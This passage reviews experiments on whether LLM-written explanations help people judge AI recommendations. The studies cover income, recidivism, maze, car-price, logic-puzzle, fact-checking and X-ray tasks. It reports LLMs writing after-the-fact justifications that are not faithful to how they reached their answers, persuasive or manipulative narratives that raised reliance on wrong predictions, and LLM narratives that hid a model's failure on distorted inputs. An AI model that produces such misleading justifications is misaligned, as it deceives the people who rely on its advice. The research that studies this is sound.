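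The three versions were similar in average length and reading level, so neither is likely to explain differences in people's decisions. But Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differed in more than persuasiveness, because the extreme narratives also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

Participants did 6 practice cases and then 20 test cases. The narrative appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and the answer buttons appeared only when the text was complete. This discouraged people from skipping the narrative but did not force them to read it, because the program's delays added up to only about 12 seconds for 200 words. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

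Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues recorded their hypotheses that more persuasive narratives would lower accuracy, raise reliance on the AI, and make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, an earlier paper that Marusich also worked on, found no significant benefit from adding rules to a prediction alone. The newer experiment found no significant benefit from fluent prose either. The narratives also had no clear effect on how well confidence matched accuracy.

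Marusich and colleagues measured reliance as the share of all predictions that a person followed, and it did change (p = 0.03). People who read neutral narratives followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only the prediction (pairwise p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive narratives fell just short of significance. Reliance tapered off with the extreme narratives, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing.

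### Where the extra reliance went

Relying more on a model that is usually right should make people more accurate, unless too much of the extra agreement is with wrong predictions. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o was right on 72% to 76% of the census cases and 67% to 69% of the student cases, or roughly 70%. At that level, extra agreement leaves accuracy unchanged only if agreement with wrong predictions rises by 7 percentage points for every 3-point rise in agreement with correct ones.

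In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated the cases in which GPT-4o was right from those in which it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling these apart, and followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. With narratives, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with correct ones, so overreliance increased. In some conditions it rose more, and people became worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

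This pattern is uncertain because each participant saw only about six wrong predictions. By the formula above, with s = 26, a comparison of two groups of 80 people can reliably detect a change in overreliance of about 12 points or more. That is better than in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but still too coarse to reliably detect small changes.

Accuracy also stayed flat, but the study could have missed a small gain from people agreeing with GPT-4o more often. If neutral narratives had raised agreement by 5 points on correct and wrong predictions alike, accuracy would have risen by 2 points. Marusich and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in accuracy between two conditions only if it was at least about 4.5 points, assuming individual scores varied only by luck. They found no sign that the narratives helped people recognize GPT-4o's errors.

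In further exploratory analyses, people took much longer to decide after reading the extreme persuasive narratives, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. The share of people who beat GPT-4o's accuracy on the cases they saw was also lower with mildly persuasive (22.5%) and extreme narratives (23.8%) than with the prediction alone (30.0%) or neutral narratives (31.2%), but these differences were not statistically significant.

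GPT-4o wrote the narratives in March 2025, and newer models came out before data collection ended. Marusich and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They compared the texts by computer on positive and negative sentiment, subjectivity, and persuasiveness, which two language models had been trained to score. Individual scores varied, but the differences between the neutral, mild and extreme versions followed a similar pattern for all three models. After also comparing the accuracy of the predictions, they concluded that an experiment with the newer models would probably not give substantially different results.

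That is a reasonable guess about tone. Whether a narrative helps someone catch an error depends on other properties, such as whether it sounds less certain when the prediction is wrong or mentions the fact that should have changed the answer. Measures of sentiment and persuasiveness do not capture these properties, and no participants used the newer texts to make decisions.

### Comparing the two experiments

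Neither experiment found that LLM commentary improved accuracy, and only Marusich and colleagues found a change in reliance. Their design differed in several ways from Li and colleagues' design.

| | Li and colleagues, first experiment | Marusich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending model | Random forest | GPT-4o |
| Writer of the commentary | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Form of the commentary | A separate comment on each feature | One narrative |
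| Real cases per person | 15 | 20 |
| People per condition | 40 to 61 on each task | 40 on each task, 80 in total |
| Feedback | After practice cases | After every case |
| Measures of reliance | Overreliance and underreliance | Share of all predictions followed |

Part of the disagreement may come from how reliance was measured. The share of all predictions that a person follows is calculated from every case, so chance affects it less than it affects overreliance, which is calculated from four to six cases. If commentary made people slightly more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice, the overall share could rise significantly while overreliance and underreliance, tested separately, were too noisy to show a significant change. Participants in Li and colleagues' study may also have become slightly more compliant without the analysis detecting it.

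The source of the commentary also differed. GPT-4o wrote in support of an answer it had chosen itself, so if it gave an executive's short hours the wrong weight, its narrative was likely to repeat the error. Commentary from a separate LLM could in principle include something the recommending model had missed. But Li and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to support the forest's recommendation, so participants never learned where the two models' assessments differed.

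GPT-4o's narratives were not necessarily faithful accounts of its predictions either. The prompt made it state the answer before the reasons, so the text that participants read could not have influenced the answer. Like GPT-4's comments on the forest, the narratives gave reasons for a decision that was already fixed.

Separate comments also leave more of the weighing to the reader than a single narrative does. Participants who read GPT-4's comment that 10 years of schooling made a high income less likely had to weigh it against the other comments themselves. GPT-4o's narrative about the executive already included this weighing and dismissed the short hours. This difference could explain why narratives raised reliance while separate comments had no detectable effect, but the two experiments can't isolate it because they also differed in everything else in the table.

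Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues followed wrong predictions more often when a narrative came with them, even though they learned the correct answer after every case. Over 20 cases, they had the chance to notice that well-argued predictions were wrong about three times in ten. In practice, people seldom get such quick feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and a judge who keeps a defendant in custody may never learn whether that person would have reoffended.

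## Why more commentary may not lead to better decisions

LLM comments may fail to improve decisions because they contain no information that separates right recommendations from wrong ones. Or they may contain useful information that readers overlook or find too laborious to check. Properties of the text, such as fluency or agreement among its parts, may also make people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it is right. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues could not distinguish these causes, so most of the evidence about them comes from other tasks and other kinds of explanation.

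### Comments with no news about whether the AI is right

A comment helps someone judge a recommendation only if comments like it appear at different rates with right and wrong recommendations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how often such a comment appears when the AI is right / how often it appears when the AI is wrong)

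The income model is right 76% of the time, so before reading any commentary, a participant should put the odds that a recommendation is correct at 76 to 24. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a plausible supporting comment appears for 90% of correct recommendations and 88% of incorrect ones. Such a comment multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.88, or about 1.02, which raises the probability that the recommendation is correct from 76.0% to 76.4%. The comment may be true and relevant, but the participant learns almost nothing from it about whether to follow the recommendation.

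Now suppose that a comment pointing clearly against the recommendation appears in 10% of the right cases and 30% of the wrong ones. (A profile can have comments of both kinds.) Out of 1,000 cases, such a comment would appear with 76 of the 760 right recommendations and 72 of the 240 wrong ones. A participant who sees one should put the chance that the recommendation is right at 76 in 148, or about 51%. The forest's advice is then little better than a coin toss, so what the participant knows about sales jobs can determine the decision.

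On the recidivism task, the forest is right only 62% of the time, and the same contradicting comment would lower the probability that it is right to 35%. A person who followed the forest except when such a comment appeared would be right about 67% of the time, five percentage points better than the forest alone.

In this example, nearly all the useful information comes from comments that contradict the recommendation. GPT-4 did write some comments like this, but Li and colleagues' first experiment did not test whether they appeared more often with wrong recommendations. A lack of new information in the comments is therefore only a proposed explanation for the experiment's result.

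GPT-4's comments may have given participants little new information. One reason to think so is that GPT-4 by itself scored 59% on the income task, lower than the 65% that people working alone had scored on an earlier version. The comparison is rough because the cases differed.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested two other kinds of explanation. In the experiment, 26 people guessed either incomes from census profiles or professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI's predictions, 10 of which were right. Half of the predictions came with LIME's weights for the features, shown as bars or as colored words. The other half came with the two most similar people from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, so participants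 could see whether the AI had been right about them.

With the weights, participants were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on biographies, close to their accuracy alone (61.1% and 60.0%). With the similar cases, they were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, more often than they or the AI were alone. Chen and colleagues noticed that both formats could contain a warning. The weights for and against a prediction sometimes nearly balanced, and the AI had sometimes been wrong about both of the similar people. The following totals combine their counts for the two tasks.

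| Warning | Appeared with wrong predictions | Appeared with right predictions | Correct decisions when the prediction was wrong and the warning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights nearly balanced | 41 of 78 | 23 of 130 | 9 of 41 |
| AI wrong about both similar people | 23 of 78 | 0 of 130 | 20 of 23 |

Nearly balanced weights were about three times as common with wrong predictions as with right ones, the same ratio as for the contradicting comment in the invented example. Participants hardly used this warning. They caught 9 of the 41 errors with nearly balanced weights and 7 of the 37 without, and few mentioned the balance when thinking aloud. Two plain mistakes on similar people were much easier to notice. The study is small and exploratory, the same cases recur in these counts, and Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for "nearly balanced" themselves. Still, the counts suggest that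 a warning has to be conspicuous as well as informative. Four GPT-4 comments for a recommendation and three against could contain the same warning as the balanced weights, and readers could overlook it just as easily.

Describing the AI's uncertainty in words may not be enough to improve decisions either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people assessed claims with an AI's advice. One of the three kinds of explanation described the system's uncertainty, which should have helped people decide when to disagree. Overreliance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation (p = 0.31), and participants had mixed opinions about how useful the uncertainty explanations were.

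In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an LLM's answers were correct. When they found the LLM's reasoning trace (the text it produces on the way to an answer) or a summary of it unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. But the explanations people rated most helpful were generated after the fact, independently of how the LLM had reached its answer. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing errors. This supports Li and colleagues' idea that a strained justification can serve as a warning, but also suggests that fluent writing can remove that warning.

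### Comments that leave the weighing to the reader

With Li and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4 wrote one comment per feature, typically that a fact might raise or lower the likelihood of a high income, without indicating by how much. It used almost the same words for a professional occupation and for a job in the private sector, although the first is much stronger evidence of a high income. A reader who counts comments treats them as equally important. For an unmarried 30-year-old dentist, the comments on age and marital status could both point to a lower income and lead this reader to predict one, although her occupation alone should make a high income very likely.

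Separate comments on each feature also omit interactions, where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Twelve years of education suggests something different about a 19-year-old, who may still be studying, than about a 45-year-old. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study reasoned this way without prompting. Some combined age, education and profession into a "career stage" and criticized the AI for giving age too little weight. Another doubted that self-employment made much difference for someone in a trade.

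Adding weights may not solve the first problem, because the LIME bars in that study gave a weight for every feature and did not improve decisions. Participants found exact weights hard to judge, and some fixated on small disagreements, such as a weight for occupation that seemed too low. When both the participant's first answer and the AI's prediction were right, participants shown weights still switched to the wrong answer in 6 of 95 decisions, compared with 0 of 88 for those shown similar cases. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these switches to details in the weights that participants disagreed with.

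One participant in Chen and colleagues' study asked for a story or a paragraph instead, saying it would make the decision easier to weigh. A narrative can also include interactions, but narratives did not improve accuracy in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

None of these experiments compared a group given separate comments with a group given the same comments plus their relative importance and interactions. The missing weights are a plausible cause of Li and colleagues' result, but these studies did not test that directly.

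### Too many comments, or the wrong ones first

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for their result. They suggest that people who saw all the comments at once had too much to process and could not pick out the essential points. People who saw one comment at a time had less to take in at each step, but the comments appeared in random order, so the most important one did not necessarily come first.

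People who stop reading early may miss the comment that matters. If only one of the seven income comments matters, a person who stops after two has a 29% chance of having seen it. With 4.9 comments, the average number that participants read when Li and colleagues repeated this condition, the chance is 70%. On the recidivism task, where the average was 4.7 of eight comments, it is 59%. These figures assume that what people have read doesn't affect when they stop.

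The first experiment did not test these explanations. Li and colleagues proposed one for the all-at-once group and another for the one-at-a-time group after neither had improved significantly. Testing the first explanation would have required groups that saw different numbers of equally useful comments, and testing the second would have required showing some participants the comments in a deliberately chosen order. The result would have been the same if none of the comments contained new information, in which case shortening or reordering the list would not have helped.

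In later experiments, Li and colleagues held the number of comments equal, and people still did better with comments chosen by an algorithm than with random ones. This is some indirect evidence that the amount of text is not the whole explanation.

### The effort of checking

People may also skip comments because checking them is hardly worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People compare the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer when the effort seems too great. In a simplified version of this account, a person checks when

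(q − p) × b > c

Here p is the AI's accuracy, q is the accuracy the person can reach by checking, b is the value of a correct answer, and c is the effort of checking, measured in the same units as b. An explanation can encourage checking by making it easier (lower c) or more effective (higher q).

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions beside it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

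The highlighted path did not change overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but it reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction on 25 by 25 mazes, but found no clear effect. Their account correctly predicted that highlights would help when the task was hard enough, but not how hard it had to be.

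The written directions made checking more laborious, because people had to read each step and trace it on the maze. People overrelied on the AI more with written directions than with highlights, on both the medium and the hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, overreliance did not differ between people given written directions and those given only the AI's suggestion. The directions contained everything a person needed to catch the error, but few people seem to have found them worth using in that form.

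In another exploratory experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group followed a wrong suggestion on the hard mazes. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was lower when each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than 1 cent. Someone who always finds the right exit by checking is 20 percentage points more accurate than the AI, which is worth an average of 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one.

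These results show that effort and reward can affect overreliance, but mazes differ from income profiles. A route through a wall is wrong, whereas a comment that 50 hours a week makes a high income more likely can be sound even when the man from sales earns less than $50,000, so reading it more carefully may not raise q. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that LLM explanations did help people catch errors on law-school logic questions, where a reader can test the steps of an argument.

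The written directions are also a poor proxy for LLM prose because people had to translate them into positions on a map, which a sentence about education doesn't require. For income profiles, prose may well be easier to use than a chart. But written directions and LLM prose both take time to read, and the raffle in Li and colleagues' experiment gave participants little reason to take that time.

But greater effort does not always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues' participants spoke their thoughts aloud on a video call with a researcher, who prompted them when they fell silent. They received $35 for a session of about 45 minutes, far more than participants in most online experiments receive. When they saw LIME's weights, they still followed many wrong predictions. When they had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer only 43% of the time in the income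 task and 41% in the biography task.

On the income task, participants who saw the weights gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong prediction eight times. Five times, they said their own sense of the answer was weak and deferred to the AI. The other three times, they found the explanation agreeable after looking at only some of the features. One participant who had studied the weights for a long time said of a prediction, "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and accepted it. Thinking hard about an explanation doesn't help much if it gives no grounds for rejecting the prediction. Thinking aloud may have changed how participants decided, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

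### Confidence that comes from having something to read

Commentary might also make readers more confident simply because it is there. In the most direct test of this idea, by Lukassen and colleagues, two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments in place of human readers.

The recommending model predicted a household's weekly electricity use from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The LLMs turned the model's SHAP values into narratives for 60 weeks, using a procedure that had produced narratives rated highly for quality in an earlier study. They then acted as judges on five tasks, with and without the narratives. The judges always had the input data and the forecast, and in the comparisons below they also had the SHAP values.

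| Task for the LLM judge | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Do the same, in the experiment with placebo text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize that a forecast from distorted inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

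The differences in the first four rows are not statistically significant. The placebo text in the second experiment was a real narrative about a different week, so it matched the correct narrative in style but not in content. Judges who received it were right 45.8% of the time, about as often as the other judges. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90, compared with 3.95 for judges who received the correct narrative and 3.81 for those who received none.

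Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and that its content made no difference, but their figures support this only weakly. The correct narratives raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the increase from the placebo narratives was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and both increases were small. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures did not raise confidence significantly.

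The last row is stronger evidence of harm. Lukassen and colleagues created unfamiliar inputs by altering the record of past consumption, making it too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones. The model produced forecasts and SHAP values from these false records, and the LLMs wrote narratives about them. An LLM has enough general knowledge to notice implausibly low electricity use in a Paris winter, yet the LLMs described the attributions as if they made sense. Their narratives matched the model's calculations but made its failure harder to notice.

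Narratives raised the share of forecasts that the judges called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3% when inputs were ordinary, and the share they wrongly called reliable from 70% to 85% when inputs were distorted. If calling a forecast reliable counts as following it, the narratives cut discrimination (the difference between the two shares) from 0.25 to 0.13.

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text, but say this needs testing in human studies. The human evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations without useful content increased people's trust. In the maze experiments, however, written directions did not increase overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, so adding text doesn't always make people more compliant. Marusich and colleagues' neutral narratives did make people follow GPT-4o more often, but their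 experiment had no placebo text to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing a paragraph.

### Agreement that people take for proof

Comments may also persuade by agreeing with one another. If the comments on age, education and occupation all favor "above $50,000", a reader may feel that three sources have confirmed the recommendation. Mishra and colleagues tested a similar situation with people, using two assessments of a car instead of comments on single features.

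Mishra and colleagues studied 240 people in Germany or Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed every listing once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Participants received the combined assessment as advice, and three independent car experts supplied the correct answers. The researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two partial assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore equally common with right and wrong advice, so by Bayes' rule it should not have changed how likely people thought the advice was to be right.

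One group of 60 saw only the combined advice. The other groups also saw the two partial assessments, written explanations, or both. Each listing stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Combined advice and partial assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
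| Combined advice with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Combined advice and partial assessments, all with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Showing people the partial assessments changed their behavior only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, people followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). They mistakenly treated agreement as confirmation, and so missed a third of the errors they would otherwise have caught. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to either rate. It was reasonable to ignore the disagreement here, because it was no sign of an error.

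The two assessments came from the same LLM, which could make the same mistake about a car whether it worked from photographs or specifications. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the assessments as independent opinions, but their data cannot confirm this. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they had no chance to learn that agreement between the assessments was uninformative.

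The written explanations had a more favorable effect. Averaged over the groups with and without partial assessments, they raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, which was significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues planned in advance. People followed right advice more often (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without), but how often they overrode wrong advice did not change measurably (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

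This is a gain in appropriate reliance as Mishra and colleagues measure it, by the share of correct final decisions. They caution against taking it as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. Discrimination between the two rose only from 0.12 with the plainest screen to 0.13 with the fullest. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, though each person saw only about four wrong recommendations. GPT-5.1 was also 75% accurate, which was better than participants in any group, so following it more often was enough to improve their results.

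The group with the most to read also made the most correct decisions, which suggests that more text doesn't always make decisions worse. However, participants in this group had only three short explanations per car, and the minimum viewing time gave them a reason to read the explanations.

Commenting on each feature creates more opportunities for agreement among the comments to mislead readers. Suppose a reader is 76% sure that the forest is right, then sees seven supporting comments. If the reader treats them as independent evidence and assumes that each is 1.5 times as common with right recommendations as with wrong ones, the reader will become 98% sure. If each comment were in fact as uninformative as the supporting comment in the invented example, seven of them would justify only 79% confidence, even if they were independent. In Li and colleagues' study they were not independent, because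 GPT-4 wrote all seven. The study did not compare unanimous sets of comments with mixed ones, so its results cannot show whether participants reasoned this way.

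## When written explanations help people catch errors

In at least one experiment, people corrected more of an AI's mistakes when they could read an LLM's explanation. Cohen and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three studies with students in science and technical subjects, two on visual puzzles and one on law-school logic questions. LLM explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy on the puzzles but made a large difference on the logic questions.

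### Visual puzzles

Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver works out the grid's rules and chooses the missing panel from eight options. In the first study, 27 participants solved up to 16 puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

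In one half of the session, the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM that explained its answer in a few lines. In the other half, it was a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap of the image regions that most affected its output.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

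Accuracy rose significantly when people saw the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation then significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy. It didn't help on the puzzles the AI got wrong, where accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. But 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and participants who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

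The second study avoided that problem by showing everything at once to separate groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. People without AI help averaged 24.6%, while the four groups with AI help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. No form of support significantly outperformed the AI's answer alone.

People who read LLM explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. People who saw the AI's probabilities for the eight options corrected 37.5%. The differences across the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

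Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the groups received advice from different AIs. Claude advised the group with LLM explanations, the neural network advised the groups with heatmaps and probabilities, and the group with no extra information received half its answers from each. Cohen and colleagues also selected ten puzzles for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some groups may have had easier puzzles, or errors that were easier to spot.

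### Logic questions

The third study used 80 students, again in groups of 20, and ten multiple-choice logic questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the recommendations, six of which were correct. The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
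| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The third column is the average of the first two, weighted by how often the AI was right (60%) and wrong (40%). For the group with LLM explanations, this is 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. This group was significantly more accurate than each of the others, and the only one more accurate than the AI itself.

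Each group made 200 decisions, 120 with right advice and 80 with wrong advice. The group with LLM explanations gave 48 more correct answers than the group that saw only the AI's answer. Based on these rates, 32 of the additional correct answers came from following right advice more often and 16 from correcting wrong advice more often. Greater willingness to follow the AI could explain the 32 additional correct answers when the advice was right, but not the 16 when it was wrong.

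The evidence that people caught more errors is weaker than the evidence that they were more accurate. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both results, which may be a copying mistake. A rough check that treats the 320 decisions on wrong advice as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the differences among the four groups. Those decisions also all concern the same four AI errors, so four different errors might have given a different result. Even with LLM explanations, people left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

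ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write one or two sentences on every answer option and how it related to the argument, so someone who doubted the recommended option could read about the others. Li and colleagues, by contrast, asked GPT-4 only to support the forest's prediction. No group read about the recommended option alone, so the benefit may have come from being able to compare the options.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

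Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail because they don't let people verify the AI's recommendation. In their view, an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it makes this verification possible. They consider it largely irrelevant to that purpose whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

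The paper's main example is a maze, where tracing a path the AI has drawn is much quicker than finding one. The comparison is to computational problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A failed check doesn't always reveal the right answer, because the maze may have another way out even if the AI's path crosses a wall.

A reader can check an explanation of a logic question using only the question itself. Suppose someone argues that everyone who voted for a plan lives in the north and Ruiz lives in the north, so Ruiz voted for it. The explanation might be that the argument fails because people who voted against the plan could live there too. The reader can confirm this by rereading the argument.

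A reader can confirm a detail that a comment mentions, such as ten years of education, but can't verify an income prediction from the profile, because two people with identical profiles can earn different amounts. The recidivism task has the same limitation, because the defendant's later conduct is not in the record.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24, which include income and recidivism predictions, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three did, but the advantage also appeared when people saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

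The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and some classifications are debatable. They judged that the written justifications in Bansal and colleagues' law-school experiment did not allow verification, but LLM explanations helped Cohen and colleagues' participants with the same kind of question. ChatGPT-5's comments on every option may have been easier to check, but without an independent measure of how easy they were to check, the only evidence for this is that they helped.

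The visual puzzles pose a different problem for the theory. The LLM explanations didn't help, even though a reader can check a claim that each row gains one triangle by looking at the rows. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into shapes takes extra mental effort, as it did with the written maze directions. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how easily people can check each explanation before they measure its effect on decisions.

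Explanations may help most reliably when they let people verify the AI's answer, but they can also help when they don't. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people guessed incomes better when they saw similar cases and the AI's mistakes on them. Those cases could show that the AI was unreliable for people like the one in the profile, even though they couldn't prove what that person earned.

### Factual answers with explanations and sources

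Factual questions should be well suited to checking, because people can look up the answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. Each person answered eight questions, and Theta was right on four. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

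ChatGPT wrote the explanations when prompted to say why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Like GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' study, it was justifying an answer someone else had supplied.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

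Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Over all eight answers, people were right about 45% of the time with neither explanations nor sources, 48% with explanations only, 53% with sources only and 52% with both.

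Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any of the sources, so most benefited less from them than they could have. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Some explanations contained enough information to show that their answer was wrong. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so the share is about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers.

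Li and colleagues hoped a strained justification would give this kind of warning. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The comparison involves only three contradictory explanations, and their questions may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that people use such warnings when they notice them. It also shows that most people can miss an error they could find with simple arithmetic. The other nine explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction.

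### Explaining why an AI is uncertain

An LLM could also explain what makes an answer uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such explanations, the fact-checking experiment already mentioned from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an LLM's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or decide that it needed more research.

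One group read explanations of the verdict, which summarized the evidence for it. Another read explanations of the LLM's uncertainty, which cited passages that agreed or conflicted and described how these affected its certainty. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
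| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who read about the uncertainty used fewer verdicts of both kinds, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Discrimination was also nearly the same in all three groups, between 0.37 and 0.39. One of the uncertainty explanations was about a claim that a windmill never repays the energy used to build it. It listed the match between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for lower certainty, which a reader would struggle to use in judging the claim.

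Warren and colleagues also chose the claims so that the LLM was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. The certainty percentage therefore didn't indicate whether a verdict was right, and explaining it could help only by directing people to useful evidence. Participants couldn't know this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The experiment can't show whether explaining uncertainty would help if the AI were less certain about its errors.

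Participants were far more interested in the evidence than Kim and colleagues' participants were in the links. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, perhaps because the documents were already on the screen. Explanations partly replaced this reading, as 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Because every group had access to the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

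### What happens when the reader is a doctor

Doctors can check many claims that a layperson has to take on trust. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested whether medical knowledge protects people from misleading text. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In each set of 20, they saw the suggestion alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the relevant part of the image, or both.

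Participants liked the text best, but it made them worse at rejecting wrong suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. Average accuracy across right and wrong suggestions did not differ significantly among the four conditions.

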